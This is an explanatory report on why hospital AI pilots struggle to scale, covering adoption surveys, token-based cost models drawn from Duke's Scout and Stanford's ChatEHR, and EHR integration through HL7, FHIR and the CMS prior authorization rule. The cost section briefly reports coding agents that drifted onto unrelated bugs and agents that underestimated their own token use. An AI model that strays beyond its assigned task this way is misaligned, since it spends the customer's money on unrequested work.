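In 2025, 73% of hospitals used AI note-taking, but in early 2026 only 28% of doctors said they used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes. The two groups don't match exactly, since many of the doctors work in group or solo practices, but a hospital can also count as a user while most of its doctors still type their own notes.

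The lowest count comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector*, Nguyen, Whaley and colleagues (2025) found that 8.3% of healthcare firms had done so in 2025, based on answers up to May. The share was 11.6% in finance and insurance and 23.2% in information services. The bureau surveys firms of all sizes, and a two-doctor practice counts as much as a chain of forty hospitals. It withholds hospital figures to protect confidentiality. The 8.3% therefore mostly reflects small practices and other small businesses, but it does show that healthcare trails other industries on the same question.

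### Why high adoption and stalled pilots can coexist

If 15 health systems each ran ten pilots, and 14 of them scaled two while the other scaled none, a survey of organisations would correctly find that 93% (14 of 15) had deployed AI. A count of pilots would also be correct in finding that more than four in five failed to scale, because only 28 of the 150 (19%) scaled.

Something similar shows up in real data. In autumn 2024, Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, asked 43 non-profit health systems how far they had got with each of 37 uses of AI. All the respondents belonged to the Scottsdale Institute, a non-profit that helps its members with information technology, and they tended to be large. Four of the uses show how much the answers varied:

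| Use of AI | No activity | Developing or piloting | Deployed in limited areas | Fully deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging and radiology | 5% | 5% | 50% | 40% |
| Early detection of sepsis | 12% | 21% | 19% | 48% |
| Prior authorization | 22% | 59% | 5% | 15% |
| Summarising outpatient records | 19% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

Nine in ten health systems had deployed AI for imaging, at least in limited areas, so nearly all of them would count as having deployed AI. But the answers for all the uses that Poon and colleagues list add up to 1,066 cases in which a health system was developing, testing or using AI. About 65% of those were still in development or on trial, 21% were deployed in limited areas, and 14% were fully deployed.

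The 65% is the share of AI projects that were pilots at one point in time, not the share that failed. Suppose a hospital starts two pilots in 2023, four in 2024 and eight in 2025, and every pilot lasts a year and then scales. At the end of 2025 it has six tools at scale and eight on trial, so 57% of its AI projects are pilots even though none has failed. Health systems were starting many new projects in 2024, when generative AI was still new to them, so a snapshot from that time was bound to include many pilots.

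Snapshots also miss failures, because a health system that tried an AI tool, disliked it and removed it would presumably report no activity for that use, just like one that had never tried it.

### What a conversion rate would require

Measuring how often pilots scale would require listing them when they start and checking all of them after the same length of time. The closest available figure is Bain & Company's finding that 30% of completed proofs of concept reached production, but it leaves out those that organisations abandoned midway and includes tools that only one department uses.

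Suppose a group of health systems lists 40 pilots and checks each one two years after it began. Ten tools have reached most of the staff or sites they could serve, eight are in routine use in one department, 14 have stopped, and eight are still on trial. The conversion rate is 10 in 40, or 25%. It would be 31% if the unfinished trials were left out, or 45% if they were kept in and any routine use counted as success. Before seeing the results, the health systems would have to decide what counts as a pilot, what counts as success, and whether to include unfinished trials. They would also need usage records, because a tool can be available at every site but hardly used.

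The reasons for stopping matter as much as the rate. If nine of the 14 pilots stopped because the tool made too many errors or saved no time, those nine correctly screened out bad tools, and cost or integration could have held back a useful tool only in the other five. Bad tools seem to be common. Of the health systems Poon and colleagues surveyed, 77% ranked immature AI tools as the first or second biggest barrier, compared with 47% for financial concerns. A hospital that sets its pass mark before a trial can later show whether it stopped for a good reason, while deciding afterwards makes it easy to blame the budget.

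A high conversion rate could be a bad sign for the same reason. Almost half of Poon and colleagues' respondents had fully deployed AI to detect sepsis early, but only 38% of those working on tools that predict patients' risks, including sepsis, reported a high degree of success. Recent studies have also questioned how accurate sepsis prediction is, so some respondents may have fully deployed tools they should have dropped.

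Existing research methods would be enough for this. The Scottsdale Institute could ask the same health systems about the same list of uses every year, add "tried and stopped" to the possible answers, and ask those that stopped why. After two or three rounds, it could follow individual projects from trial to full use or cancellation.

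## Why the cost of AI is hard to predict

Hughes's summary of what keeps healthcare organisations from moving beyond pilots lists unpredictable costs first. Nurses' pay is among a hospital's largest expenses, but the finance director knows a year ahead roughly what it will be. An AI tool may cost far less, but its bill is harder to predict because it depends on several quantities that nobody has measured when the hospital sets its budget.

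For a tool that charges by use, the bill has these parts:

> monthly cost = tasks × [calls per task × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + staff review per task] + fixed costs

A task is one piece of work, such as one prior authorization request. A call is one exchange in which the software sends text to the model and gets text back. Input tokens make up the text sent, including the model's instructions and the patient's notes, and output tokens make up the text returned. An output token usually costs several times as much as an input token. Staff review is the pay of whoever checks the result. Fixed costs cover licences, integration, monitoring and training, which the organisation pays for however much its staff use the tool.

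A pilot shows some of these terms much better than others. The price per token is on the provider's website, and the team can count tokens per call, though only for the patients in the trial. But forty volunteers can't show how often 3,000 colleagues will use the tool. Calls per task will look low if the team starts with simple requests, as most teams would. Review time may be higher or lower in the pilot than in later use, because people in a trial check everything, while later users may skim the results or distrust the tool and take longer. The fixed costs may hardly appear if the vendor's engineers connect the tool for free and the project lead trains everyone over one lunch.

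### Ten thousand requests a month

Suppose a health system uses AI to prepare 10,000 prior authorization requests a month. This example uses invented quantities and real prices. According to Morph's guide *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, until 30 November 2026.

In the simplest design, the software sends the model 20,000 tokens of notes and coverage rules in a single call and gets back a draft of 1,000 tokens. The input costs 4 cents and the output 1 cent, so each request costs 5 cents and the month's requests cost $500.

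An agent that works through the request in steps might make 30 calls, averaging 40,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each. Each call costs 9 cents, each request $2.70, and the month $27,000. The calls are longer because agents commonly resend their whole work history to the model at every step. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 1,400 at each step will average about 40,000 over 30 calls. If it needed 60 calls, the total input tokens would triple, because the later calls would be the longest.

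With either design, someone has to check the request before it goes to the payer. A five-minute check at $60 an hour adds $5 per request, or $50,000 a month.

Google's price list had both of Argon's rates doubling on 1 December, to $4 and $20. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), another guide, gives the same date. The table shows the example at the old and new prices, before any fixed costs:

| Design and token prices | Model charges per request | Model charges per month | Including staff review |
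|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, $2 and $10 | $0.05 | $500 | $50,500 |
| Single call, $4 and $20 | $0.10 | $1,000 | $51,000 |
| Agent, $2 and $10 | $2.70 | $27,000 | $77,000 |
| Agent, $4 and $20 | $5.40 | $54,000 | $104,000 |

At the old prices, the model accounts for 1% of the total cost when the task takes a single call, and cutting the review from five minutes to four would save twenty times what the model costs. When an agent does the task, the model's share is 35% at the old prices and just over half after the price increase. A health system that used November's prices in its 2027 budget would have budgeted for only half of the model's cost.

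Prices also differ widely between models. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) gives list prices for input, collected on 21 September 2026, that range from $0.75 per million tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash to $10 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Terra was listed at $2 and Claude Opus 5 at $5. Large customers may negotiate discounts.

### What Duke and Stanford spent

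Duke Health in North Carolina runs a tool called Scout, which answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and cites the notes it used. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks between September 2025 and early August 2026, with model charges of about $131,000. The average was about $1.70 per task with a recorded cost. The average task used about 1.2 million tokens, close to the figure for the invented agent above.

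The average hides large differences, both between tasks and over time:

| Scout tasks | Median cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $1.35 | $3.48 |
| First week of August 2026 | $0.27 | $1.12 |
| 30 days to 23 September 2026 | $0.09 | $0.25 |
| Searches of the patient's whole record | $1.51 | $3.70 |
| Searches of the last 30 days | $0.13 | $0.49 |

The mean cost per task is always well above the median because a few tasks are very expensive. The organisation pays for every task, so its budget has to use the mean, but a short pilot may include few of the expensive tasks. Staff who estimated the bill from a typical task in August would have expected about a quarter of the true cost.

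Yeh and colleagues attribute part of the fall in cost to a change in the menu of date ranges. In May, 31.7% of tasks searched the patient's entire history, then a standard option. By July the team had replaced that option with a two-year window, although users could still enter earlier dates by hand. Nobody could have predicted this saving from the price list, and a finance director could easily have overestimated the bill. Monthly tasks grew about tenfold from February to July. If July's mean cost per task was close to that of early August, multiplying February's mean by July's volume would have given roughly three times the actual spending.

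Uptake was just as hard to predict. Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts on 9 July, and weekly model charges rose from about $4,000 just before the launch to nearly $12,000 at the end of the month. But use had already jumped in June without a launch. Tasks rose by 55% from one week to the next because existing users were doing more with Scout; active users rose by only 9%, and there were fewer first-time users than the week before. The fifth of users who ran the most tasks per active day accounted for 60.5% of the cost over the whole period, so the bill from a forty-person pilot could depend on whether it included four such people or twelve.

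Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR does much the same job as Scout at a far lower reported cost. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatEHR's chat interface had roughly 100 daily users and cost about $1,500 a month in model charges, or $0.16 per query. The paper's totals imply an average of about 0.8 million tokens per query, so longer records aren't the main reason Scout cost more. Stanford seems to have paid much less per token, possibly because of cheaper models, discounts for repeated text or its contracts.

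Both figures leave out part of the tool's cost. Yeh and colleagues counted only model charges, and Shah and colleagues mention the IT staff who developed the interface but don't say what their time cost. At $1,500 a month, the model costs $18,000 a year, much less than one software engineer's salary.

Training is another cost that token counts don't include. By 6 August, 2,671 Duke clinicians had completed a compulsory course that took about 11 minutes on average, or about 490 hours in total. At $120 an hour, the rate Shah and colleagues use for physicians, that time was worth about $59,000, or 45% of Scout's model charges for the whole 11 months. The true figure is probably lower because residents and physician assistants earn less.

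### Which uncertainties average out

Some variation in cost is random. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on eight different models on 500 software-repair problems, running each agent four times on every problem. For the same agent and problem, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Agents in hospitals do different work, but they can also take more or fewer steps to complete the same task.

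This random variation matters less as the number of requests grows. In the example, a request costs $2.70 on average. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual requests typically fall from that average, is $5.40. The average of a sample is typically off by the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. For a pilot of 100 requests, that is $0.54, or 20% of the average. For a month of 10,000 requests, it is about $0.05, or 2%, which changes a $27,000 bill by $540.

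Other uncertainties affect every request at once, so a higher volume doesn't cancel them out:

| Change from the plan | Agent's model charges per month |
|---|---|
| None | $27,000 |
| Staff send 15,000 requests, not 10,000 | $40,500 |
| Calls average 60,000 input tokens, not 40,000 | $39,000 |
| The agent makes 45 calls per request, not 30 | $40,500 |
| Token prices double | $54,000 |
| All four | $175,500 |

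The effects multiply, so four errors that each look survivable produce a bill six and a half times the planned one.

Record length is one of these shared uncertainties. Cahoon and colleagues found that the records of 1,000 randomly sampled Stanford patients averaged about 465,000 tokens each. Records also grow, because clinicians copy old notes into new ones. Cahoon and colleagues cite earlier research in which the median outpatient note became 60% longer between 2009 and 2018. If a health system buys a hospital with longer notes, every task will cost more there.

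Longer records can also push a call into a higher price band. For one earlier model, Google listed $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. A prompt of 199,000 tokens therefore cost about $0.40 and one of 201,000 about $0.80. Argon's price doesn't depend on prompt length.

The number of steps is harder to forecast than the length of records because it depends on how the agent behaves. Bai and colleagues compared agents' token use with experts' estimates of how long a human would need for each problem. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. The agents also predicted their own token use poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never higher than 0.39 (1 would be a perfect match), and all of the models guessed too low.

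Agents also do work that nobody asked for. Blake (2026), in *Google's $200 Billion AI Bet Faces Agent Efficiency Gap*, describes Google research from 6 November on coding agents that started working on unrelated bugs. Those sessions took 70% more steps and used 77% more tokens than sessions where the agent stayed on task. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) identifies more ordinary kinds of waste, such as repeating information the agent already has or fetching the same data twice.

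### Who pays when use is higher or lower than expected

A customer pays for the tokens, calls or tasks it uses under usage-based pricing, and a fixed fee for each person with access under per-user pricing. Suppose one vendor charges $30 a month for each of 1,000 clinicians, and another charges $1 a task. The first vendor's monthly bill is $30,000 however much the clinicians use the product. The second vendor's is $8,000 if 400 clinicians run 20 tasks each, and $60,000 if all 1,000 run 60 each.

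With a per-user fee, the health system bears the risk that people won't use the tool, even if it's a popular one. Four weeks after Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts, about 2,100 clinicians had taken the course and used Scout. If Duke had been paying a vendor per account, about three-quarters of the accounts it paid for would have been idle. The vendor bears the risk of heavy use, at least until the contract comes up for renewal. It may protect itself by limiting usage or switching to a cheaper model, so buyers need to check whether the contract allows either.

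With usage-based pricing, the health system doesn't pay for idle accounts, but its bill can rise with heavy use, long records and agents that stray from their task. Bai and colleagues point out that customers also pay for the tokens an agent uses when it doesn't finish its task. They argue that flat subscriptions suit chatbots, whose typical users consume a limited amount, but that usage-based pricing will probably remain the most practical option for agents until their consumption is easier to predict.

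A price per completed task would shift some of the risk to the vendor. If a vendor charged $4 for each finished prior authorization, it would cover the cost of any extra steps, and the health system would only have to forecast how many requests it sends. The vendor would want a margin for that risk. The two sides would also have to agree on what "finished" means, since otherwise the vendor would be paid as much for a badly prepared request as for a good one.

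A health system can also buy hardware and run a model itself. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the cost of a server with eight high-end Nvidia chips at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. That comes to about $17,000 a month, less than the hypothetical agent's $27,000. But the server costs that much even in a month when nobody uses it, so the cost per token is low only if the server is busy. Clinics are busy on weekday mornings and quiet at night, so a server large enough for the morning would sit idle for much of the week.

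### The costs that organisations don't expect

In its infrastructure survey, Google Cloud asked IT managers from all industries which hidden costs were most significant when scaling generative AI. Operational complexity and engineering came first at 81%, followed by infrastructure and direct usage costs at 62%, and workforce and talent at 57%.

The first category includes the hours engineers spend patching agents together across separate systems and the running cost of security and compliance. The second includes fees for moving data out of a cloud, growing storage and specialised hardware that sits idle. The third covers the high pay of AI specialists and the time needed to train existing staff. Much of this counts as fixed costs in the formula, so a hospital that forecasts only its token bill will miss it.

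Like the 60% figure for reported challenges in the November report, these percentages don't show how serious the problem was for each respondent. The first category is also very broad, which helps explain why it had the highest percentage.

In the report's foreword, Google Cloud vice president Nirav Mehta interprets the 62% more narrowly, as the share of leaders paying an "inference tax" because of their old systems. (Inference means running a trained model.) CIO Dive repeated that interpretation. Respondents were asked about hidden costs in general, though, not whether old systems had caused them. A company's hidden cost could have been idle hardware that it bought last year.

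In a Google Cloud survey, 39% of managers named cost management as a main challenge in scaling inference and 46% named security, according to Virtualization Review's *Agentic AI Pushes Enterprise Infrastructure Toward an Upgrade Cycle, Google Report Says*.

### Ways to control the bill

The simplest control is a cap on spending. A health system can limit calls per request, tokens per user or the monthly total. A monthly cap fixes the maximum bill, but the tool may stop working before the month ends, and staff who rely on it must then do the work by hand. A cap per request most affects patients with long and complicated records, whose requests also take the longest to prepare by hand. But such a cap may reduce quality only slightly. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was highest in runs of intermediate cost and didn't improve in the most expensive ones, which involved more repeated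 viewing and editing of the same files.

Switching to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its rates of $0.75 and $3.75, would lower the invented agent's cost by $1.69, to about $1.01 a request. But if the cheaper model's drafts took two more minutes to check, the extra review would cost the health system $2, more than it saved by switching. A model that is cheaper per token may also need more tokens. On the same problems, two of the models that Bai and colleagues tested used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5 did.

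Some jobs don't need a language model. In *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026), a system that made five language-model calls per patient cost about 10 cents each time, while conventional statistical models cost a tiny fraction of a cent. The language model is worth paying for only where it improves predictions enough to change a patient's care.

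For narrow, repetitive jobs, a hospital can train a small model and run it on its own hardware. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) explains how to calculate the break-even point for a model that extracts findings from radiology reports. The number of reports needed each year is the cost of building the model, spread over three years, divided by the saving per report. If the model costs $3,000 to build and saves a cent per report, the hospital needs 100,000 reports a year to break even. A hospital that does this can no longer switch to a better model just by changing a setting.

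With caching, the provider keeps text that the model has already processed and charges less when the agent sends it again. For the earlier model with the $2 input price, Google charged $0.20 per million cached tokens. If 36,000 of the 40,000 tokens in each of the agent's calls came from the cache, a request would cost about $0.76 instead of $2.70. But Google also charged $4.50 per million tokens for each hour of storage. Keeping the 36,000 tokens for 12 hours while the payer considered the request would cost $1.94, which would cancel the saving. The hospital must also accept that the provider holds patients' text for longer. Even at the lower price, cached text was the largest item when Bai and colleagues broke down the costs of one model.

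Batching means sending many calls together and accepting a later answer. Google charges half price for this. It works well for the single-call design, because a request prepared overnight is usually soon enough, but it saves only $250 a month. Batching would save more with the agent, but each of the agent's 30 calls depends on the answer to the previous one, so it would have to wait 30 times.

A health system can also put several questions about the same patient into one call, so the model reads the record only once. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York worked on grouping tasks like this in 2024. At $2 per million input tokens, the input for ten questions about a 20,000-token record costs 40 cents in separate calls and about 4 cents in a single call. But the model may overlook or confuse some questions when it has many to answer, so the hospital has to test all the questions together.

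Sending the model less of the record saves money on every call, as Duke's shorter search windows did. But for a prior authorization, the payer may want proof that the patient tried a cheaper drug first, and the patient may have taken that drug four years ago.

Cahoon and colleagues instead kept the whole period but removed duplicated text. Their software, TRACE, deleted 47% of the text in the 1,000 Stanford records, most of it copied from earlier notes. Average accuracy on their test tasks hardly changed. But reviewers judged that up to 6.6% of the characters they examined in the deleted passages were the author's own writing. When predicting severe bleeding after childbirth, the model also missed more true cases with the shorter notes, but it raised fewer false alarms.

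TRACE's projected net savings for Stanford are between $1 million and $13.6 million over three years, depending on the model. This assumes one query for each of about two million patient encounters a year, with each query covering the patient's full record at list price. In late 2025, clinicians were using ChatEHR at a rate of only about 100,000 queries a year. Even the smallest projected saving, $0.17 per query, is more than the average total cost of a ChatEHR query, which was $0.16. ChatEHR costs $18,000 a year to run, so Stanford couldn't save millions on it, but TRACE may well be worth using because processing the whole archive would cost only about $13,000.

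In tests on coding tasks, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that carefully worded instructions could substantially reduce token use for some tasks, and that a cheap trial run could help predict the cost of a new one. Before signing a contract, a hospital could run a similar trial on a few hundred past requests from every department. That would measure record length and the number of steps the agent takes much better than a pilot in cardiology alone, though it wouldn't show how many people will use the tool.

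### Falling prices

Yeh and colleagues report that the models Scout uses became more than 70% cheaper after its initial deployment. If tokens keep getting cheaper, health systems might only need to wait. A hospital that keeps doing the same task in the same way will benefit. In the example, a 70% cut would reduce the agent's charges from $27,000 to $8,100 a month.

But organisations rarely keep doing the same task in the same way. Moving from a single call to an agent multiplied the model charges by 54, and prices would have to fall by 98% to offset the increase. CIO Dive reports that the research firm Gartner expects inference costs to drop over the next four years, but doesn't expect companies to see direct savings, because agents use more tokens than simpler tools.

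Individual prices can also rise. Besides the increase for Argon, one batch rate on Google's price list will double from $0.375 to $0.75 per million input tokens on 1 January 2027, and Morph reports that two of the cheaper Flash models will double in price that day. A health system can protect itself by negotiating a fixed price for the length of its contract, or by building tools that let it change models, though retesting a tool after each change takes staff time.

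Even a large fall in prices would leave most of the bill in the example unchanged. If the agent's charges fell to $8,100 a month, the health system would still pay $50,000 for staff to check the requests, for a total of $58,100.

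## Connecting AI to records and other hospital systems

In the example of 10,000 prior authorization requests a month, the AI agent was assumed to have access to patients' records and payers' rules. Arranging that access is a separate and often large job. In Google Cloud's infrastructure survey, 43% of IT managers across all industries named difficulty integrating with "legacy APIs and data sources" as one of the biggest gaps in their infrastructure for AI agents. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed set of commands that one program can use to request data or actions from another, and legacy systems are old ones still in use.

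This was the most common of the three gaps in the published results, ahead of a lack of specialised databases (36%) and weak security for agents that use several systems (35%), though 57% of the managers didn't choose it. Neither this figure nor the nearly 60% in the November report shows what the work involves, which is easier to see by following a single request.

### One request in seven steps

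Suppose a doctor orders an MRI scan for a woman with back pain, and her insurer pays for such scans only after six weeks of physiotherapy. To get the approval, an agent needs access to several systems:

| Step | Where the data is | What the agent must be allowed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the patient | Hospital registration system, insurer's membership list | Search for people by name, birth date and member number |
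| Read the record | EHR, records shared by other hospitals | Open this patient's notes, results and orders |
| Find the payer's rule | Insurer's website or API | Log in for the hospital and look up the scan |
| Gather evidence | EHR notes and scanned documents | Open attachments and copy from them |
| Draft the request | The agent's own storage | Keep patient data for a short time |
| Send it | Insurer's website, fax line or API | Submit a request in the hospital's name |
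| Write the result back | EHR, scheduling system | Change the status of the order |

The first step fails if the patient has two records, perhaps because an emergency department once registered her under her maiden name. An agent that opens only one record may miss the physiotherapy. If it too readily assumes that similar names belong to the same person, it may send the insurer another patient's history.

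The agent can read the record with the access rights of the employee who started it or through its own account. An account that can open every record is simpler to set up, but then one fault can expose any patient's data. Duke's security reviewers examined this risk before the health system opened Scout, its record-search tool, to most clinicians. Yeh and colleagues report that an early standalone version relied on the EHR to determine which patients' records a user could see and didn't enforce those limits itself. The developers fixed this before the launch. Testers also tried to extract one patient's data while working in another's record, and failed.

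Reading a record can also take too long. Shah and colleagues report that Stanford's ChatEHR answered most queries within 20 seconds but took up to 50 seconds for large records, with two-thirds of that time spent assembling the record. For the most complex patients, assembly took over 95% of the time, so a faster model would have saved little. At Duke, one in ten Scout tasks took more than two and a half minutes.

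Programs usually stop waiting after a set time, called a timeout. If the agent then reports an error, a person can try again. It's more dangerous if the agent continues with an incomplete record. In May 2026 Duke's developers found a rare fault of this kind. The component that fetches evidence could fail midway, and Scout could in principle answer without evidence. They moved the check for evidence to just before the final answer. In the MRI example, a similar fault could produce a request stating that the patient had no physiotherapy, only because the search stopped early.

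The insurer's rule may exist in several versions. In *The policy behind the API must keep pace with coverage rules*, Block (2026) points out that a prior authorization API depends on the insurer keeping its medical policy, code lists, clinical rules and questionnaires aligned. If the insurer cuts the requirement from six weeks to four in its policy but not in its questionnaire, an agent that follows the questionnaire will wrongly hold back some requests, and the hospital can't correct the insurer's files.

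Evidence is often the hardest part. Suppose the patient had her physiotherapy at an outside clinic, which faxed a letter that the EHR stores as an image. The agent needs software to turn the image into text, and the software may misread a date. The doctor's note may say only "6 wks PT, no better", and the agent has to work out that PT means physiotherapy and that the patient completed it.

Designers also limit how much outside material a tool reads. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The assistant takes only discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from other hospitals and clinics, and only the ten most recent. It takes up to 20 documents from the hospital's own files, within a limit of 50,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 words.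 These limits are sensible for a doctor who wants a quick overview, but they might exclude a physiotherapist's letter from last winter.

Drafting the request needs the least integration, because by then the agent has the text it needs. Sending it is riskier, because if the connection drops before the insurer confirms receipt, the request may or may not have arrived. Sending it again could create a duplicate case, while waiting could leave the patient without one. A shared request number would prevent both problems, but both systems have to support it.

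Finally, the approval has to get into the EHR. If the hospital lets the agent read the EHR but not write to it, an employee has to type in the approval, and if nobody does, the patient waits for a scan that her insurer has already agreed to pay for. Write access is technically possible: the software in *FHIR-Former*, for example, stores its predictions in hospital systems as standard risk assessments. But a doctor can disregard an inaccurate risk score, whereas a wrong approval status could lead to a scan that nobody will pay for.

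*A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI at Severance Hospital in Seoul returns a draft to the EHR for a doctor to accept, edit or reject. The same arrangement would work for approvals, though each one would take a little staff time.

### HL7 version 2 and FHIR

Hospital systems exchange data mainly through standards from the organisation Health Level Seven (HL7). Version 2 of its messaging standard dates from the late 1980s. When something happens, such as an admission or a new blood result, one system sends another a short text message with the details in a fixed order, separated by vertical bars. This works well for announcing events but badly for looking things up, because a tool connected today won't have last year's messages. Version 2 also has many optional fields and lets hospitals add their own, so a link built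 for one hospital rarely works unchanged at another.

HL7's newer standard, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR, pronounced "fire"), divides the record into standard units called resources, such as a patient, a test result or a prescription. A program requests them over the web, much as a browser requests a page. The agent could request all the patient's documents since January. A related standard, SMART on FHIR, lets an outside application open inside the EHR with the user already logged in and the current patient selected. Saint-Luc connected its assistant to its Epic EHR this way.

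Stanford tried several methods before settling on FHIR. According to *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the ChatEHR team began with the EHR's reporting database, which updated only once a night. The team then added live version 2 messages, but keeping the two sources consistent was complex. FHIR solved that problem, though making the data complete, timely and reliable still took significant engineering. Some data, such as referral records and details of organ transplants, doesn't come in FHIR format, so the team's platform processes it in its original form.

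FHIR standardises the format of data more than its contents. It can deliver the physiotherapist's letter with a date and an author, but the letter is still an image. Two hospitals may still use different local codes for the same test. FHIR also can't establish whether two records belong to the same woman. It defines how to write data to an EHR, but each EHR accepts only the kinds of writing that its vendor and the hospital have enabled.

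Severance had to decide which data to standardise before it could use FHIR. Its EHR contained 2,201 document forms. After many meetings with clinicians and the medical records team, Severance selected 989 and converted them to FHIR. It dropped the others for reasons such as inconsistent use or a lack of text. A hospital has to make such decisions itself, because they depend on how its staff fill in the forms.

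### The federal rule on prior authorization

A US federal rule should make it easier to find the payer's requirements and send the request. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2024), which runs the large public insurance programmes, requires many payers to offer a prior authorization API, generally from 1 January 2027. The rule covers Medicare Advantage plans (private insurance paid for by Medicare), state Medicaid and children's health programmes, and insurers on the federal marketplace.

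Pennic (2026) names three FHIR guides for the exchange in *ONC and CMS Launch 10-to-12-Week ePA Testing Sprints*. Coverage Requirements Discovery lets the hospital's software check whether a scan needs approval. Documentation Templates and Rules supplies the payer's questions and can fill in some answers from the record. Prior Authorization Support carries the request and the reply. If all three worked, the agent in the example wouldn't need to search the insurer's website, but it would still need the faxed letter.

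TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026) reports on a November survey by the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange (WEDI), which advises the government on health IT. Only one in ten payers was completely ready, nearly two-thirds were at least halfway, and 17% hadn't started. Many had trouble connecting to other systems. 62% of payers said the project had cost more than expected, and none said it had cost less.

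WEDI's surveys can be small. The February round had 86 responses, with 52% from payers (about 45) and 5% from providers (about four), according to Becker's *Where do healthcare leaders stand with APIs*. In that round 10% of payers hadn't started, and that share seems to have risen by November. Payers are unlikely to have undone their work, so a different mix of respondents probably explains the rise.

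On 12 November, CMS and the federal office for health IT announced voluntary tests of the standards in real workflows (Landi, 2026, *ONC, CMS move electronic prior authorization into real-world testing*). The tests run for 10 to 12 weeks, so one that began on the day of the announcement would end on 21 January at the earliest, three weeks after the deadline.

The rule also leaves out many requests. It doesn't oblige hospitals to use the APIs, and fewer than a tenth of the providers in WEDI's November survey had fully implemented them. It doesn't cover drugs, though CMS (2026) proposed in April to add them from October 2027 and to make FHIR the standard for all healthcare organisations that exchange prior authorizations electronically. Nor does it cover employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves. *Five major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe,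 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and other employers pledged in October to reform prior authorization in their own plans.

In January, a hospital's agent will deal with some payers that have a working API, some whose API is late and some that aren't required to have one. The hospital will have to maintain its website and fax connections alongside the new APIs, so the rule may increase integration work for a while.

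### Why the work arrives at scaling

A pilot team can avoid nearly all of this integration work. An analyst can export 200 old records, remove the duplicates by hand and give the model plain text. A pilot at one site deals with only one EHR and one set of forms, and an employee can copy each finished draft into the insurer's website.

If the copying takes six minutes per request, a pilot with 20 requests a week would spend two hours a week on it, too little for anyone to mind. At 10,000 requests a month, it would take 1,000 hours, the work of about six full-time employees. At $60 an hour, that would cost more than twice the agent's model charges.

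In January 2024, Stanford launched its first tool, SecureGPT, a secure website where staff could use language models with patient data they pasted in themselves. Shah and colleagues found that having to paste in data limited adoption for tasks that needed a lot of the record, and this was one of their reasons for building ChatEHR.

Having to copy text by hand doesn't always stop a tool from spreading. In the Canadian province of Alberta, doctors use a tool that listens to patient visits and drafts the notes. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* reports that an institutional restriction prevented a direct link to the EHR, so doctors paste in each note. Use still grew after the pilot, though the project's developers concluded that they should have planned the integration earlier. One paste per visit is tolerable, but a prior authorization may need text from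 a dozen places.

Some security problems also appear only as the number of users grows. Scout's first users outside its clinical trial were 213 people who had worked with the developers before. By the security review, which ran from January to early April 2026, Scout had more than 500 users in a single access group, too many for the existing periodic checks of who should have access. The reviewers also wanted logs that someone other than the developers could verify, so the team sent Scout's logs to Duke's central logging system.

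### What integration took at four hospitals

Few hospitals have published how they connected a language model to their EHR. These four accounts come from the people who did it:

| Hospital | Timeline | Reported resources | Extent of use | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | First experiments April 2023, full launch September 2025 | 57 authors on the report | Over 3,400 active users by July 2026 | Shah and colleagues |
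| Duke | Trial September 2025, full launch July 2026 | Three-month security review, then further approvals | 2,635 users by August 2026 | Yeh and colleagues |
| Severance | Project start June 2024, first routine use November 2024 | Under $1.5 million, including equipment and labour | Two types of document | Kim and colleagues |
| Saint-Luc | One-month pilot, then the whole hospital | $400,000 server, shared with other projects | 1,028 users in five months | Griot and colleagues |

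The timelines don't start at the same point. Duke's ten months begin with a working product that grew out of two earlier projects, while Stanford's 29 months include early experiments. Severance was fast partly because its tool does much less. It drafts emergency discharge summaries and pre-anaesthesia assessments, and doctors can't give it any other task. The $1.5 million also covers training Severance's own bilingual model, which a hospital that buys access to a commercial model wouldn't need.

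None of the accounts gives the hours staff spent on integration. The Stanford paper has 57 authors, which suggests that many kinds of specialist were involved, but few of them can have worked on ChatEHR full time. Shah and colleagues credit placing the data scientists inside the IT department, where they could work directly with the people who run the network and connect the EHR. A small rural hospital may not have any data scientists.

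All four are also large teaching hospitals that completed their projects. Hospitals that give up seldom publish a paper about it, so the typical project probably takes longer or achieves less than these did. Griot and colleagues suggest that other hospitals could run smaller models on hardware that costs less than $50,000, which would make the server cheaper but wouldn't reduce the work of connecting it.

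### Separate links or a shared layer

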